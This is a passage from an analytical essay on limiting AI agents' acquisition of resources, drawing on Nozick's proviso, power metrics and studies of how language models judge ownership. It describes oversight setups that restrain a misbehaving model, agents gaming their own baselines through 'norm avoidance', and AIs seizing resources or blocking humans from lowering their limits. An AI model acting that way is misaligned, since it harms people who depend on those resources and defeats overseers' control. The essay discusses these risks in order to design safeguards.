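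*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to current AI agents. Several overseers, which may be weaker AI models, score each proposed action and a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing. The penalty is the total difference between these scores. Its weight rises after a harmful outcome and falls after a safe one, so that the long-run rate of harm settles at or below a target the user chooses. In tests on programming tasks, weak overseers restrained a stronger model that was trying to misbehave. The method suits an agent that makes thousands of small decisions, but it offers less protection against appropriating nearly all of a resource, which an agent may need to do only once.

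### Measuring lost power

A loss of power is harder to measure than income, which appears in accounts, because it concerns what people could have done. Researchers have recently proposed ways to estimate it. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) study how bystanders are affected when an AI assistant helps someone else. For example, an assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager makes it harder for everyone else to meet.

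Researchers measured a bystander's power by how strongly her actions influence what happens later, and compared it with her power under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. They trained assistants to increase one user's power in simulated rooms with walls and movable boxes. Depending on the conditions, the bystander lost power in 27 to 96 percent of the layouts. More capable assistants did not always do more harm.

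This measure can detect losses that reachability misses, such as when someone can still get into a room but only because somebody else opens the door. Widerquist and van der Vossen have a similar concern, since they object to people having to depend on an owner.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose giving an AI system the goal of increasing human power, and suggest that this might be safer than having it maximise utility directly. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they derive a formula for that power from a list of desirable properties. A person who is certain to attain whichever of k goals she chooses has power log₂ k, so doubling the number of goals adds one unit. The system does not need information about which goals people actually have.

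Heitzig and Potham combine individuals' power in a way that gives the most weight to the weakest. Suppose two people can each attain 8 goals. In a simple version of the formula, if one of them falls to 4, no gain to the other can make up for it. But if she falls only to 5, the total still rises if the other can attain more than 20. The proviso would forbid both losses. Their system maximises human power instead of obeying a constraint, so it might also seize resources to keep them from a less generous rival.

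Both measures estimate what people can achieve given how the AI system behaves. Like a count of permitted actions, they miss the power of an owner who could refuse but nearly always says yes. A better test would calculate what people could achieve if the system stopped cooperating. That requires predicting behaviour nobody has yet seen, and such a prediction is harder to check than a payment.

### How language models judge ownership

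An agent also needs to recognise which things already belong to someone. In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the ownership judgements of 24 language model configurations with those of 108 people in China. They wrote 42 short scenarios in which two to four parties had competing claims, and asked respondents to divide 100 points among the parties. Each model answered every scenario five times.

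On average, a model's answers resembled a person's about as closely as two people's answers resembled each other (0.698 and 0.700, where 1 means identical). But the models agreed with one another more than people did, and they split ownership more evenly.

| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity within the group | 0.700 | 0.829 |
| Evenness of each division (0 = all to one party, 1 = equal) | 0.506 | 0.788 |
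| Scenarios with one shared view | 18 | 28 |
| Scenarios with distinct camps | 14 | 5 |
| Scenarios with scattered views | 10 | 9 |

In the scenario closest to original appropriation, one person digs a piece of amber out of the sand on a public beach, but a wave carries it off before she can pick it up, and somebody else finds it. People typically gave all 100 points to the second finder. The models fell into two groups, one typically giving him 40 points and the other 70. Locke thought that acorns become the gatherer's when he picks them up, which favours the human answer. An AI system that judged as these models did might claim a share of any deposit it had uncovered but never collected.

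Models also gave more weight to labour when materials were valuable. In one set of scenarios, somebody uses another person's materials to make a rabbit out of grass, a sword out of iron or a necklace out of gold. The maker's average share was 43 points lower for gold than for grass among people, but only 21 points lower among models. People disagreed about the sword, with one group typically giving the maker 14 points and a larger group giving 70. The models converged on 70. Other scenarios varied how far the public recognised a later holder as the owner. When recognition was greater, models gave that holder 16 points more, while people gave about 4 points fewer.

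Xiao and colleagues point out that the scenarios mostly concern everyday objects, that all the participants came from China, and that a model's answers may not predict how it would act. The scenarios also test judgments about who owns a thing, not about how much anyone may take before too little is left, so a model could match people's answers perfectly and still have no grasp of the proviso.

### Agents that estimate their own effects

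If an AI system applies the rule itself, it estimates both what will happen and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose its exclusive rights to a region of space last until other people would have reached it. If they would have arrived in 30 years and the system predicts 60, the error gives it 30 extra years. Nobody can later observe when they would have arrived, so the system has little reason to correct a mistake that benefits it.

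Some methods rely heavily on the agent's own predictions. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline, and the agent imagines the consequences before acting. This may work well in a simple simulation, but an agent that underestimates what others could do with a resource would also underestimate how much they lose by its taking it.

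*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that outsiders can use an AI system's behaviour to narrow down how much harm the system believes it does. The paper defines this harm as the expected improvement, according to the system's own model of the world, if the system had made a default decision instead. But even knowing the system's estimate exactly would not show that it was right.

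Training may also teach a system to exploit the rule. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) warns that agents trained to follow norms are prone to "norm avoidance", which it compares with the way other agents exploit flaws in their rewards. An agent under the proviso might, for example, avoid learning about its neighbours' plans so that it could honestly predict that they would never have used the resource. It would be safer for someone else to choose the baseline before the agent acts. Public rules could set an expiry date for each kind of claim, as patent law does for inventions, though some dates would be wrong.

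### When every agent complies

A hundred agents pump water from an aquifer that will collapse if more than 60 of them do so, and it collapses. If any one agent had done nothing, the other 99 would still have destroyed the aquifer, so each agent's pumping leaves V_i(after) equal to V_i(baseline) for everyone who relied on the water and therefore complies with the rule.

In 2020, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* noted that existing work had studied the side effects of a single agent. Yang and colleagues add bystanders, but their simulations still have only one assistant that learns.

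If the hundred agents are copies of one system, the designer can compare the result with what would have happened if none of them had pumped. Their joint baseline is then a working aquifer, and they fail the test together. This comparison is harder to make when the agents have different owners and none of them knows what the rest will do. A quota would work better in that case, because an agent allowed to take at most a hundredth of what the aquifer can safely supply could comply without predicting the others' behaviour. The equal-share proviso has this practical advantage over the Nozickian one, provided that somebody counts the agents.

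### A limit on taking more than a task needs

A simpler rule would forbid an AI system from acquiring more than its task requires. An inspector could check compliance by comparing what the system holds with a budget, without working out what anyone else would have done.

The system should not set the budget itself, because it could always estimate that its task needs a little more. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) explains the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that even a modest goal could lead an AI to use up everything. An AI told to make exactly a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it might keep building computers to check.

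A budget also has to cover legal rights, not just energy and materials. Arbel and colleagues count these rights among the resources an AI agent will want, because it may be unable to pursue its goals without permission. An agent could stay within a limit on electricity and still collect exclusive licences that kept everyone else out.

The flat limit and the proviso often conflict. If a task needs 10 units of water and the last well in a desert holds 10, the flat limit lets the system take it all, but the proviso forbids this unless the system compensates the people who relied on the well. If the system instead takes 20 units from the sea for the same task, it breaks the flat limit but harms nobody, so the proviso allows it. If a designer imposed both rules, the flat limit would restrict how powerful the system became even when the proviso permitted more, though a large enough task would justify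 a very high limit.

### Why a moral system may still be dangerous

Even a system that applied the proviso perfectly might not be safe. D'Alessandro argues that an AI system can follow a respectable moral theory and still threaten humanity. His main examples involve deontological theories, which hold that some actions are wrong whatever good they would do. Many deontologists think that avoiding harm matters far more than providing benefits. A system that accepted this might conclude that people should stop having children, since every life contains some suffering.

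Such a system might respect a ban on killing and look for permissible ways to reduce births. D'Alessandro mentions that it could acquire a large share of the resources civilisation depends on and refuse to sell them at affordable prices. The Nozickian proviso would forbid this if it left people worse off than under common use. But if the system supplied abundant new energy from space and people grew to depend on it, reducing their supply to what they would have had without the system might comply with the proviso and still make raising children very expensive.

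D'Alessandro himself makes the connection with Nozick. He thinks libertarian theories may avoid some of the dangers of other kinds of deontology, but he raises the problem of someone who appropriates all of a scarce, vital resource. Many libertarians would limit property rights in that case, but he doubts they have a principle that would reliably prevent a catastrophe and still protect strong self-ownership. A strict enough proviso could stop some monopolies, but it would not govern how an AI system used the resources it was permitted to take.

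He therefore recommends putting safety first when it conflicts with morality and the possible harm is catastrophic. One of his reasons is that people can usually reverse a safety measure, but may be unable to reverse a disaster. This supports setting a low limit on what an AI system may acquire, even if it could take more without wronging anyone. People could raise a low limit later, but if the limit were high, a system that had become dominant might prevent them from lowering it.
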